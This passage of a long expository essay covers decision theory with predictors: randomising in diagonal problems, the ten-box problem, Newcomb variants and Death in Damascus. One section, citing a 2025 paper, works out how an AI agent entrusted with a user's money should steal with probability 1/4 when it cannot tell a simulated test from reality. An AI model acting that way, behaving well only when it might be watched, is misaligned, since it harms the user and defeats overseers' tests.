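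In the named-rule version, the other player may use different probabilities *q₁*, …, *qₙ*, and matches XDT with probability *p₁q₁* + … + *pₙqₙ*. If XDT is uniform, this probability is 1/*n* whatever the player does, so Always-left, Switcher and XDT itself all lose the same amount on average. If XDT is not uniform, it takes some act with probability below 1/*n*, and a rule that always returns that act does better than XDT.

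| XDT's choice | XDT's average loss | Lowest average loss for another rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 acts, deterministic | $100 | $0 |
| 2 acts, left with probability 0.7 | $58 | $30 |
| 2 acts, fair coin | $50 | $50 |
| 10 acts, deterministic | $100 | $0 |
| 10 acts, uniform | $10 | $10 |

When XDT tosses a fair coin between two acts, it still pays the penalty half the time, but no rival can expect to pay less. On any one occasion, a rival can be lucky and avoid a penalty that XDT pays. The commenter who proposed random bits in *Identity and quining in UDT* describes a variant that reduces the role of luck. The predictor measures XDT's probabilities and penalises each player according to how likely XDT was to choose that player's act. If XDT chooses uniformly among ten acts, a charge proportional to that probability would cost every player exactly $10.

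### Matching pennies and fixed points

For the player, a diagonal problem with two acts is a game of matching pennies in which XDT chooses the opponent's move. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own), and in it both players choose by tossing a fair coin. XDT must also choose this way to prevent any player from beating it.

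For nobody to beat XDT in its own problem, XDT's choice has to be a best reply to itself. No deterministic choice is, because the best reply to left is right and the best reply to right is left. Let *p* be the probability that XDT goes left. Swapping the two acts turns *p* into 1 − *p*. This exchanges 0 and 1, the two deterministic choices, but leaves 1/2 unchanged, so 1/2 is a fixed point of the swap.

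Every continuous map from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point, because its graph must meet the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. Brouwer's theorem extends this to higher dimensions, and so to probability distributions over any finite number of acts. With ten acts, a map that replaces each act with the next, and the tenth with the first, changes every deterministic choice but leaves the uniform choice, which gives each act a probability of 1/10, unchanged.

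John Nash used fixed-point theorems to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. He also showed that if a game looks the same from both players' positions, it has an equilibrium in which they use the same probabilities. So if a problem's payoff depends only on the player's act and on one act that the predictor draws by running XDT, there is some set of probabilities with which XDT would be a best reply to itself, even if some acts are worth more than others. This result may not cover a predictor that responds to the probabilities themselves.

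### When one act is worth more than the other

The best choice for XDT may not be the one that stops others from beating it. The following example is an original calculation and not a published result. The first act is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and a match costs 2. XDT takes the first act with probability *p*, and the predictor's run of XDT makes an independent draw. The average payoffs are:

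- Always-first: 1 − 2*p*
- Always-second: −2(1 − *p*)
- XDT: *p* − 2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = −4*p*² + 5*p* − 2

XDT's payoff is highest where the slope, 5 − 8*p*, is zero, so at *p* = 5/8.

| Probability that XDT takes the first act | XDT | Always-first | Always-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 5/8 | −0.4375 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3/4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

When XDT takes the first act with probability 5/8, it earns as much as it can in its own problem, but Always-first earns more. At 3/4, both acts have the same expected payoff, so no agent earns more than XDT, but XDT earns 0.0625 less than it did at 5/8. Moving from 5/8 to 3/4 adds 0.125 to XDT's expected payoff because it takes the more valuable act more often. The move also raises its chance of a match from 0.53125 to 0.625, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.1875. Always-first already takes the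 first act every time, so the move only increases its chance of a match.

When the acts are equally good, the uniform choice both maximises XDT's payoff and stops anyone from beating it. Here the acts are not equally good, so XDT has to give up some of its own payoff to avoid being beaten. The own-copy version removes this conflict because every player faces a copy of itself, and 5/8 is the best choice for every program whose two runs draw independently.

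The size of the penalty also matters, because a deterministic rule can be unbeaten when the better act is worth more even after the penalty. If the penalty were only 0.5, an XDT that always took the first act would earn 0.5, and a rule that avoided the match by taking the second act would earn 0. This doesn't contradict the proof that every deterministic rule loses its own problem, which relies on the acts being equally good.

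*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) contains a related example with unequal payoffs. An AI agent can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and gives it nothing to manage if the simulated agent steals. The agent cannot tell which run is real, so it must steal with the same probability *p* in both. It receives 1 if it invests both times and 3 if it invests in the simulation and steals in reality. Its expected payoff is therefore:

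(1 − *p*)² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²

The agent does best by stealing with probability 1/4, which gives an expected payoff of 9/8, compared with 1 for always investing and 0 for always stealing.

The agent could do better still if its two runs could coordinate. An agent that knew which run was real would invest in the simulation, steal in reality and get 3. Without knowing this, it could still get an expected payoff of 3/2 if exactly one run were certain to steal and the other to invest, because the theft would succeed half the time. Independent draws make the two runs differ only some of the time. Coordination would also help in a diagonal problem, because two runs that were certain to differ would never incur the penalty.

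### Should a good decision algorithm be deterministic?

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that a good decision algorithm should be deterministic, a requirement that seems odd if chance helps in these problems. Topper's reason is that an algorithm that maximises expected utility should return the same result whenever it gets an identical problem, at any time or place.

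Topper anticipates the objection that the best strategy in many games is a random one. He answers that the algorithm's list of possible acts includes mixed acts, such as tossing a coin to decide. Two agents that run the same algorithm may both deterministically choose the coin toss and still act differently because their coins may land differently.

In a diagonal problem, that answer can affect whether the agent is certain to lose. If "toss a fair coin" is on XDT's list, XDT can return it in both runs and match only half the time. The algorithm is deterministic in Topper's sense, but the agent's behaviour is not deterministic, because the coin decides whether it goes left or right. If the list contains only "left" and "right", or if the coin is a pseudorandom generator with a copied seed, Topper's requirement guarantees that the runs match and the agent loses.

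How the algorithm breaks ties can also matter. Topper assumes some arbitrary rule for choosing between equally good acts. Suppose an agent rates left, right and a free coin toss as equally good, and always takes the first such act on its list. If left comes first, its copy also goes left and the agent loses $100. So Topper's claim is compatible with doing well in a diagonal problem only if the algorithm can choose a truly random act and does so.

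### What a simulator learns in game theory

Game theorists who study simulation make different assumptions about what a simulator finds out. In the 2023 model of Kovařík and colleagues, one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any randomising, so in effect the simulated player has no independent random bits.

Kovařík and colleagues give an example close to the own-copy problem. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. Without simulation, the second player can pick uniformly at random. If *N* is 10, the numbers then match one time in ten and the second player gains 0.8 on average. If the first player can simulate the second for free, the numbers match every time and the second player loses 1. Against an opponent who picks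 uniformly, the first player would gain by simulating at any price below 1.8. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that in every zero-sum game, the option to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off.

They say that whether simulation could reveal the result of randomising depends on the setting. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that it can, and distinguish two kinds of simulation. *Pure-strategy simulation* reveals the action the other player will take, while *mixed-strategy simulation* reveals only the probability of each action.

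They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can simulate the robot. If the robot chooses each move with probability 1/3, Alice learns nothing useful from mixed-strategy simulation, but pure-strategy simulation lets her win every time. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, either kind of simulation reveals the move, because Bob made his random choice before Alice examined the robot. For the same reason, a random seed doesn't break the match if the program draws it before the predictor copies the program.

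The predictor in the 1/*n* calculation learns something else again, because it sees the result of one separate run with its own random draw. The user in the investment example is in the same position. For a player with two acts, the chance of a match under each assumption is:

| What the predictor learns | Player tosses a fair coin | Player goes left with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself, including the result of the draw | 1 | 1 |
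| The act from one separate run | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Only the probabilities, and it forecasts the likelier act | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Other models fall between these cases. Kovařík and colleagues mention games with espionage, in which a player pays for an unreliable signal about the other's actual choice, and "oracle games", in which paying more improves the chance of learning that choice.

Hidden randomness can make cooperation possible. In an example from the 2023 paper, two people consider starting a business together, and one of them will keep their profit in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess is very unlikely to work. But if the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money, so the account holder will refuse to go into business. According to the 2024 paper, a randomly generated password solves this problem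 if simulation reveals only the probability of each password.

Chance can also prevent cooperation. In the 2024 paper's trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, and loses $100,000 if it steals from her. She can pay $2,000 to simulate it first. If the simulation reveals the robot's actual act, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than they would without simulation. If it reveals only probabilities, Bob can send a robot that cooperates about 83% of the time, which is just often enough for Alice to be willing to trust it once she has paid for the simulation. Her expected gain from trusting is then zero, so she can't expect to recover the $2,000. The only equilibrium is for her to walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

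The result changes if Alice can also trust Bob partially, which gives her less to gain and much less to lose than full trust. To win her full trust, Bob's robot has to cooperate about 88% of the time, since at any lower rate she would prefer partial trust. At that rate, she profits enough to pay for the simulation, and if simulating is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both gain.

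## Predictors that respond to the agent's probabilities

If XDT randomises evenly, it is protected from a predictor that draws a single act from its decision rule. A predictor can get round this defence by calculating XDT's probabilities and setting the payoffs according to them. It can do this without knowing XDT's random bits.

### The ten-box problem

The second problem that drnickbone posted in 2012 uses ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. One contains $1 million and the others are empty, and a player who takes more than one box wins nothing. Before the player chooses, the predictor simulates a TDT agent in the same problem and puts the money in the box that agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one.

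Suppose the simulated agent takes box *i* with probability *pᵢ*. A TDT player uses the same probabilities, and the money is in the box with the smallest one, so:

P(TDT player wins) = min(*p*₁, …, *p*₁₀) ≤ 1/10

The limit is 1/10 because ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be larger than 1/10. The player reaches this limit only by taking every box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, and the money goes into box 1.

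A CDT or EDT agent can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and be certain to win. A TDT agent can't prevent this by choosing other probabilities, because an outsider who can calculate them will always win by taking the box the TDT agent is least likely to choose. With *n* boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning is at most 1/*n*.

The outsider's advantage over a uniform TDT agent comes entirely from the tie-break. Suppose the TDT agent takes box 7 with probability 0.1 − 9ε and each other box with probability 0.1 + ε. The money is in box 7 for any ε above zero, however small, but moves to box 1 when ε is zero. The predictor's response is therefore discontinuous at the uniform distribution, which would otherwise protect the agent. If the predictor broke ties at random, a uniform TDT agent would leave the money equally likely to be in any box, and nobody could expect to win more than 10% of the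 time.

For the outsider to be certain of winning, the predictor also has to calculate the probabilities exactly from the agent's program. drnickbone describes the predictor as running "multiple simulations", but a sample would almost never show a ten-way tie. If the predictor ran a uniform agent 1,000 times, each box would come up about 100 times, give or take ten, and which box came up least would be nearly random. An outsider who took box 1 would win slightly more than 10% of the time.

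One reader suggested that TDT agents could exploit this need for precision by varying their probabilities so slightly that the predictor can tell which box has the lowest probability but a CDT agent cannot. In drnickbone's version, the most powerful TDT agents choose the box with a "logical coin", a calculation with a definite answer that only they and the predictor can work out. An outsider who simulates weaker TDT agents sees ten equal probabilities, takes box 1 and is probably wrong. TDT agents still win no more than 10% of the time, but now the outsider does no better. This works only if the outsider has less computing power than the predictor. An outsider estimating the probabilities by sampling would need millions of runs to detect a difference of 0.0001.

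### Favourite and unlucky numbers

The 10% limit assumes that the player and the simulated agent use the same probabilities. But many programs could count as TDT agents, and in a follow-up post drnickbone looks for ways they could benefit by acting differently from each other.

In the simplest strategy, each agent has a favourite box, 1 or 2, and always takes it. The agent determines its favourite by applying a hash function to its source code, including its stored state. A hash function turns a text into a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same text, so about half of all TDT agents favour each box.

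If the simulated agent's favourite is box 1, boxes 2 to 10 tie at probability zero, and the money goes into box 2. If its favourite is box 2, the money goes into box 1. A TDT player therefore wins if its favourite differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time if the predictor picks the simulated agent at random and does not reveal which one it picked. An outsider knows only that the money is in box 1 or box 2, and also wins half the time.

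Two groups are better than any larger number for this kind of strategy. Suppose there are *k* groups, each group avoids a different one of the first *k* boxes, and each agent chooses evenly among the other *k* − 1. The money is then in the box that the simulated agent's group avoids. A player belongs to a different group with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, and then takes the right box with probability 1/(*k* − 1), so its chance of winning is 1/*k*.

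Publishing the simulated agent's code defeats the favourite-number strategy, because an outsider can calculate the favourite and take the other box. drnickbone suggests a different strategy if the simulated agent also reads this code and can recognise it as its own. An agent identical to the published program takes each box with probability 1/10, and every other TDT agent takes box 1. The simulated agent therefore chooses uniformly, and the money goes into box 1. Every TDT player wins except an exact copy of the simulated agent, which has a 10% chance of winning.

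A predictor can also defeat favourite numbers without publishing any code. It simulates many TDT agents and puts the money in the box that they are least likely to take as a group. Nobody's favourite is between 3 and 10, so the money goes into box 3 and every TDT player loses. No other strategy can raise the average TDT player's chance above 10%, because the money is always in the box with the lowest average probability. The group does best by making that average equal across the boxes, and an outsider then wins by taking box 1. In another variant, the predictor samples agents of all kinds from its projections of the future. If nearly all of them follow TDT, the result is almost the same, although the problem never mentions TDT.

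The "unlucky number" strategies also apply to a less obvious case raised in the comments, in which the player reads the simulated agent's code, but the simulated agent reads the code of another TDT agent that the predictor picked at random. Each agent uses a hash to get an unlucky number from 1 to 10 and makes the box with that number the one it is least likely to take. The player therefore knows where the money is. How often a TDT player can use this depends on how the predictor measures the simulated agent's probabilities.

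Suppose first that the predictor runs the simulated agent many times, shows it a new random code each time and combines the results. The strategy has two parts:

- If the code it reads has a different unlucky number from its own, the agent takes that code's unlucky box.
- If the two numbers are the same, it takes the shared unlucky box with probability 1 − ε, and each other box with probability ε/9.

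Over all the runs, the simulated agent takes its own unlucky box with probability (1 − ε)/10 and each other box with probability 1/10 + ε/90. Its unlucky box is therefore always slightly less likely than the others, so the money goes there. The player wins with probability 9/10 + (1 − ε)/10 = 1 − ε/10. If ε is 0.01, the player wins 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that the predictor shows the simulated agent only one code, and calculates its probabilities in that single situation. The same strategy would win only about 10% of the time. A simulated agent that is certain to take someone else's unlucky box leaves the other nine tied at zero, and the money goes into the lowest-numbered of them. To prevent this, the agent has to make its own unlucky box the unique minimum whatever code it reads:

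- If the numbers differ, it takes the other agent's unlucky box with probability 1 − ε, its own with probability 0, and each of the remaining eight with probability ε/8.
- If the numbers are the same, it takes the shared unlucky box with probability 1/10 − ε, and each other box with probability 1/10 + ε/9.

The player now wins with probability 0.9(1 − ε) + 0.1(0.1 − ε) = 0.91 − ε, or about 91%. A similar strategy with *k* groups wins with probability close to 1 − 0.9/*k*. This is about 55% for two groups and highest for ten, one for each box.

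| What the predictor simulates | Code the player reads | Best strategy above for TDT agents | TDT player wins | Outsider wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random TDT agent | None | Favourite number | 50% | 50% |
| One TDT agent, which reads its own code | Simulated agent's | Uniform if identical, otherwise box 1 | 10% if identical, otherwise 100% | 100% |
| One TDT agent, over many runs with random codes | Simulated agent's | Unlucky number, first version | Nearly 100% | 100% |
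| One TDT agent, in one run with a random code | Simulated agent's | Unlucky number, second version | About 91% | 100% |
| Many TDT agents, as a group | None | Uniform | 10% | 100% |

Both unlucky-number strategies fail if the predictor withholds the simulated agent's code, because the player can't find out its unlucky number. The first version also fails if the predictor shows the simulated agent its own code. That agent then nearly always takes its own unlucky box, so the predictor puts the money in a different box while other TDT players look for it in the unlucky one. The second version still wins about 91% of the time in that case.

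### A simulated program drawn from all programs

The chance that a predictor simulates the player's own program also matters in Newcomb's problem. In the *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, the predictor draws a program at random from a huge but finite set. Each program in the set has its own number, reads two numbers as input, answers "one box" or "two boxes", and halts within some very large number of steps. The predictor runs the drawn program with that program's number as both inputs, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the answer is "one box". The player's program then reads its own number and the drawn program's number, which are equal only if the predictor drew the player's program.

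Consider two candidates. *Matcher* takes one box if the numbers are equal and both boxes otherwise, while *Grabber* always takes both.

| Player's program | Predictor draws Matcher | Predictor draws Grabber |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Grabber | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor draws any other program, Matcher and Grabber both take two boxes and earn the same amount. A programmer who wants to earn the most should therefore write Grabber. But a program that reads two equal numbers seems to face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where taking one box is worth a million.

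The post lists three common ways to argue for one-boxing in the ordinary problem, but here they do not all lead to the same choice. The first is to follow whichever policy would have been best to commit to in advance, which is now to take both boxes. The second is to choose the best output for one's own decision function, wherever someone runs it. This favours one box, since the predictor ran the same function. The third is to consider that the program may itself be the predictor's simulation. A program that reads two equal numbers is almost certainly the simulation, because a simulated program always reads equal numbers and a player's program hardly ever does. It should therefore take one box, so that the player's opaque box is full.

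A commenter explains the conflict by noting that every program has an "evil twin", which makes the opposite choice and which the predictor is equally likely to draw. If Matcher and Grabber were the only programs, Matcher would earn $500,500 on average and Grabber $501,000. One-boxing looks better only if it increases the share of one-boxers in the set, which no program can do. Once the program learns that the numbers are equal, it faces a perfect predictor, and one-boxing wins. The two arguments reach different conclusions because one uses the probabilities from before this discovery and the other uses those from after it. A program could try to treat its twin differently, but this more complicated program would have its own twin, just as Switcher 2 had its own diagonal problem.

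Wei Dai's UDT1.1, a version of UDT, uses the earlier probabilities. It chooses its mapping from inputs to actions before it looks at the input, so it takes both boxes. This seems to be the right advice for a programmer, though Grabber's average advantage is tiny, at $1,000 divided by the number of programs. One reader noted that the programs might not have time even to compare their two numbers. The problem's inventor suggested telling them only whether the numbers are equal.

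### Penalising a distribution

A predictor can also penalise an agent for the probabilities with which it chooses its answers. In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a reader called V_V objected on these grounds to using independent random bits as a remedy. The predictor can work out the agent's probabilities, so someone can construct a problem that penalises any particular distribution.

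Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the post and proposed the random bits in its comments, replied that such a problem is easy. The predictor runs copies of the player many times to measure their distribution, then compares the result with a distribution specified in the problem, so the player knows which distribution to avoid and can choose another.

A player can often avoid a fine on certain probabilities at little cost. Suppose the own-copy problem has two acts and a $100 penalty for matching, and the predictor also fines any player whose probability of going left is strictly between 0.45 and 0.55. A player who goes left with probability 0.55 avoids the fine. Its chance of matching its copy is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so it loses $50.50 on average, compared with the $50 it would lose by tossing a fair coin if there were no fine.

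Kosoy's reply is less convincing if the problem forbids all the useful distributions. Nozick comes close to this with his rule that the opaque box stays empty if the player consciously randomises in any way, such as by tossing a coin or letting the colour of the next object they see decide. A player who wants to one-box loses nothing under that rule, but a similar rule in the own-copy diagonal problem would make a loss unavoidable. If the predictor fined randomisers $100, a deterministic player would lose $100 for matching its copy, and any other player would lose at least $100 for randomising.

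Such a fine would also make XDT do worse than its rivals in the named-rule version. If XDT tossed a fair coin, it would pay the fine every time and the matching penalty half the time, losing an average of $150. Always-left would lose only $50. A deterministic XDT would avoid the fine but still do worse than a constant rule.

### Random bits that the copies share

Kosoy then proposed a harder problem that works without forbidding randomising. She called it a hybrid of Newcomb's problem and the "anti-Newcomb" problem from her post, in which the predictor simulates a named rule. In the hybrid, the predictor runs copies of the player to measure the player's distribution over choices, does the same for XDT, and penalises the player if the two distributions are close.

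Suppose there are two acts, left and right, and the predictor penalises a player whose rate of going left differs from XDT's by less than 10 percentage points. A player who follows XDT has the same rate as XDT, whatever that rate is, and so is penalised. Independent random bits don't help, because they affect the player's copies and XDT's runs in the same way. Always-left avoids the penalty unless XDT goes left more than 90% of the time, and in that case Always-right avoids it.

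Nash's theorem doesn't help XDT here, because it relies on payoffs that are averages over acts, so that a mixture of two equally good replies is as good as either one. If XDT tosses a fair coin, Always-left and Always-right both escape the penalty. But a player who tosses a coin on every run to choose between them goes left about half the time, and so matches XDT and is penalised.

Kosoy's solution is to give the agent random bits that all its copies share and nobody else can access. Whoever creates the agent could supply them as a "password" before the predictor makes any copies. The agent can then choose its probability distribution over actions at random, because every copy reads the same password and chooses the same distribution.

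Kosoy doesn't show the calculation, which depends on how the predictor supplies passwords to XDT. Suppose the predictor gives XDT a new password for each run, and XDT uses one bit of the password to choose between left and right. XDT then goes left in about half of the runs. A player who follows XDT has one password, so its copies all go left or all go right. The two measured rates are therefore far apart, and the player is never penalised.

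The predictor might instead use a single password for all its runs of XDT. If XDT still used one bit to choose between left and right, all those runs would go the same way. A player who follows XDT would then match half the time, while a rival who tossed a coin on every run would never match. XDT can prevent this by using its password to choose a rate of going left. Suppose the predictor divides the possible rates into ten equal bands, and penalises any player whose rate is in the same band as XDT's. XDT's password selects a band at random, and its independent bits then produce a rate within that band. Whatever the player's rate is, XDT's has a one in ten chance of being in the same band, so everyone has the same risk of a penalty, as in an ordinary diagonal problem with ten acts.

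| How XDT chooses | XDT's measured rate of going left | Rate for a player who follows XDT | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin on each run | About 50% | About 50% | 1 |
| Password selects an act; new password for each run of XDT | About 50% | 0% or 100% | 0 |
| Password selects one of ten bands; one password for all runs of XDT | In a random band | In a separately drawn random band | 1/10 |

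V_V objected that hiding the password "defeats the purpose of Omega being a predictor". Kosoy answered that she was looking for a theory that does as well as possible on the widest possible natural class of problems. In her view, CDT is optimal when the payoffs depend only on the act the agent performs. If secret shared bits are allowed, the class is still much wider than that and includes Newcomb's problem.

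Her answer is right about Newcomb's problem. The player's copies have the player's password, so the predictor can run one to see what the player will do. The password doesn't help in the own-copy diagonal problem, because sharing it makes the player and its copy choose alike. An agent that might face either the own-copy or the hybrid problem needs both shared and independent bits.

V_V's objection is stronger against the hybrid problem. The solution fails if the predictor can find the player's password and give it to XDT, because the two programs then behave alike again. A predictor that runs copies of the player could normally read their memory, including the password. Kosoy's solution therefore works only against a predictor that can run a copy but cannot inspect or reuse what the copy has stored. Such a predictor can still forecast the player's act, but it is weaker than one that can also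 read the copy's memory.

### Newcomb's problem with a player who randomises

Randomising can also be worthwhile in Newcomb's problem when the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, even though the usual arguments favour one definite act. Neal considers a predictor that runs three good but imperfect simulations of the player and forecasts whatever the majority do. He assumes that the simulations differ only because the player randomises, and that the simulated and real players all take one box with the same probability *p*.

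At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability:

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The player's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is 6,000,000*p*(1 − *p*) − 1,000. The payoff is highest at about *p* = 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than a player gets by always taking one box.

The gain comes from the majority vote. If the player takes both boxes with a small probability *x*, the extra $1,000 adds $1,000*x* to the expected payoff. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3*x*², so the gain exceeds the loss when *x* is small enough. With a single simulation, the box would be empty with probability *x*, and the player would do best by always taking one box. The gain from randomising also grows with the amount in the transparent box. If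 that box held $100,000, the best *p* would be about 0.983, and randomising would add about $843 to the million.

Neal checks that players would still want to randomise when they came to choose. He assumes that the simulations are conscious, so each player has a 1/4 chance of being the real one and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. A simulated player affects the forecast only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected advantage of taking one box is therefore:

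−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

The advantage of one-boxing is zero at the same *p* that maximises the expected payoff. At a slightly higher *p* it is negative, so players would want to one-box less often, and at a slightly lower *p* they would want to one-box more often. CDT and EDT agree on this calculation because Neal assumes that a player's beliefs about the other instances depend on the known *p* and not on the result of the player's own draw.

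The same formula has a second stable solution, which Neal does not discuss. If every instance always takes both boxes, each player gets $1,000 and has no reason to change, because one simulation choosing differently can't alter the majority. The calculation shows that 0.99983 is stable once players are near it, but not that they will reach it from every starting point.

Neal argues that the eight-cent gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated players should count as one person who must always make the same choice. The gain is small, but his conclusion follows from his assumptions, because the gain exists only because the players can choose differently while using the same probability.

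Other predictors would give different incentives. Neal mentions one, which he attributes to Aaronson, that fills the opaque box with probability *p* if it foresees that the player will take one box with probability *p*. A predictor could also simply forecast the likelier act. For a player whose choice of *p* determines the predictor's response, the four rules compare as follows:

| Predictor's rule | Chance that the opaque box is full at *p* = 0.9 | Best *p* | Highest expected payoff |
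|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: empty if the player randomises | 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Aaronson: full with probability *p* | 0.9 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Neal: majority of three simulations | 0.972 | About 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| Likelier act | 1 | Just above 1/2 | Just under $1,000,500 |

The last rule rewards randomising most, because any *p* above one half fills the opaque box, and lowering *p* towards one half raises the player's chance of taking the extra $1,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty at exactly one half, there is no best *p*, because the player can always improve on a value above one half by moving slightly closer to it. As in the ten-box problem, the difficulty arises because the predictor's response changes abruptly at a tie.

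## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory advise

If an agent in a diagonal problem has no independent random bits, or has to name a single act, it needs a way to rank the acts. CDT, EDT and FDT rank them differently when the predictor punishes whichever act it predicted. CDT has the most trouble because its ranking can reverse as soon as the agent expects to follow it.

### Death in Damascus

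The story of Death in Damascus comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man flees from Damascus to Aleppo overnight and finds Death at his door, because Death had expected him in Aleppo all along. In the version that Gibbard and Harper turn into a decision problem, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city that person will be in.

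Yudkowsky and Soares attach numbers to the story. Survival is worth $1,000,000, the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, and Death never makes a mistake.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Apart from the cost of the journey, Death in Damascus is the own-copy problem with two acts, because the man loses if he chooses the same city as Death's model of him.

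Let *q* be the probability that Death is in Damascus. The book's entry is already there and the man's choice cannot change it, so a CDT agent uses the same *q* to value both acts:

- Stay: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Suppose he is 90% sure that he will stay. Since Death is always right, he must also be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so CDT advises him to flee. If he takes the advice and becomes 90% sure that he will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing only $99,000, so CDT advises him to stay. Deciding on either city therefore gives him a reason to prefer the other. Newcomb's problem has no such loop, because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent believes about the forecast.

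### Ratifiability and deliberation to an equilibrium

One repair is to require that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that CDT would still rank it highest for an agent who knew it was going to perform it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is.

If the man is uncertain where Death is, however, he may have no reason to change his mind. When *q* is 0.5005, staying and fleeing are both worth $499,500, because the extra 0.05% chance that Death is in Damascus exactly offsets the cost of the journey.

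Causal decision theorists have described how an agent might reason its way to this point. The procedure goes back to Brian Skyrms, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later developed it:

1. Assign each act a starting probability between 0 and 1, but not 0 or 1 themselves.
2. Calculate how CDT values each act, given those probabilities and what they imply about the forecast.
3. Move a little probability towards the act with the higher value.
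4. Repeat until nothing changes.

If a man starts out 80% sure that he will stay, he values staying at $200,000 and fleeing at $799,000. He might lower his confidence to 70%, which changes the values to $300,000 and $699,000, then lower it again. If his steps are small enough, he ends up 50.05% sure that he will stay.

He still has to choose a city. William Harper held in 1986 that he must carry out the mixture itself by choosing at random with its probabilities. Joyce allows him to pick either city by any arbitrary tie-break, since both have positive probability and he values them equally.

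This procedure makes his beliefs consistent with CDT's advice, but it doesn't save him from a predictor that can foresee the tie-break. He knows he will die in whichever city he chooses, yet he ranks the acts as if each gave him about an even chance of survival, and nearly half the time he spends $1,000 on a useless journey.

EDT and FDT both advise him to stay, because he can expect to die either way and fleeing adds a $1,000 fare. Under EDT, his expected payoff is $0 given that he stays and −$1,000 given that he flees. An FDT agent gets the same figures by supposing that its decision function returns each act in turn, and that the entry in Death's book changes to match.

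### An unpredictable coin at a small price

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee Δ, the merchant will toss a fair coin that sends the man to Aleppo on heads and keeps him in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee that the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. The journey itself is free in this version, and survival is worth 10.

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
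|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

For a CDT agent, Aleppo is worth 10*q* and Damascus 10(1 − *q*), while the coin is worth 5 − Δ for any *q*. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. CDT therefore always ranks at least one city above the coin, however small the fee.

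Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about people who choose a city for themselves. They survive 1% of the time, so each city is worth 0.1 under EDT, and an EDT agent would pay any fee below 4.9. An FDT agent would pay too, because it assumes that if its function outputs a city, Death has almost certainly predicted that city.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same offer for $1 in their version and call the refusal "wildly irrational". A CDT agent that deliberates to an equilibrium still has no reason to pay, because it then values the coin, before the fee, at $499,500, the same as each city.

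The CDT agent refuses to buy the coin even though it agrees that people who buy it survive half the time and people who don't almost never survive. It refuses because it compares the acts under suppositions in which Death's location is independent of its own. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) blame CDT's "dependency hypotheses", which are the agent's views of what does and doesn't depend causally on its act. They consider these systematically impoverished and offer FDT as a remedy.

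### Yucheng Lu's defence of CDT

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts that CDT rejects the coin but denies that this is a mistake. If the man can randomise in his head, or toss the penny he would have given the merchant, he has no reason to pay for randomness. This argument is correct, but it does not cover the case in which the merchant has the only unpredictable coin.

For that case, Lu asks how Death could predict the man at all. A CDT agent that has deliberated to an equilibrium has no reason to prefer either city, so its final act looks random even to itself. Lu considers two ways Death might still predict it. Death could fit a statistical model to the man's past, but that past contains nothing like this encounter. Death could also simulate the man's reasoning in full, but Lu argues that the simulation would stop at the same equilibrium, because the reasoning does not select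 a city.

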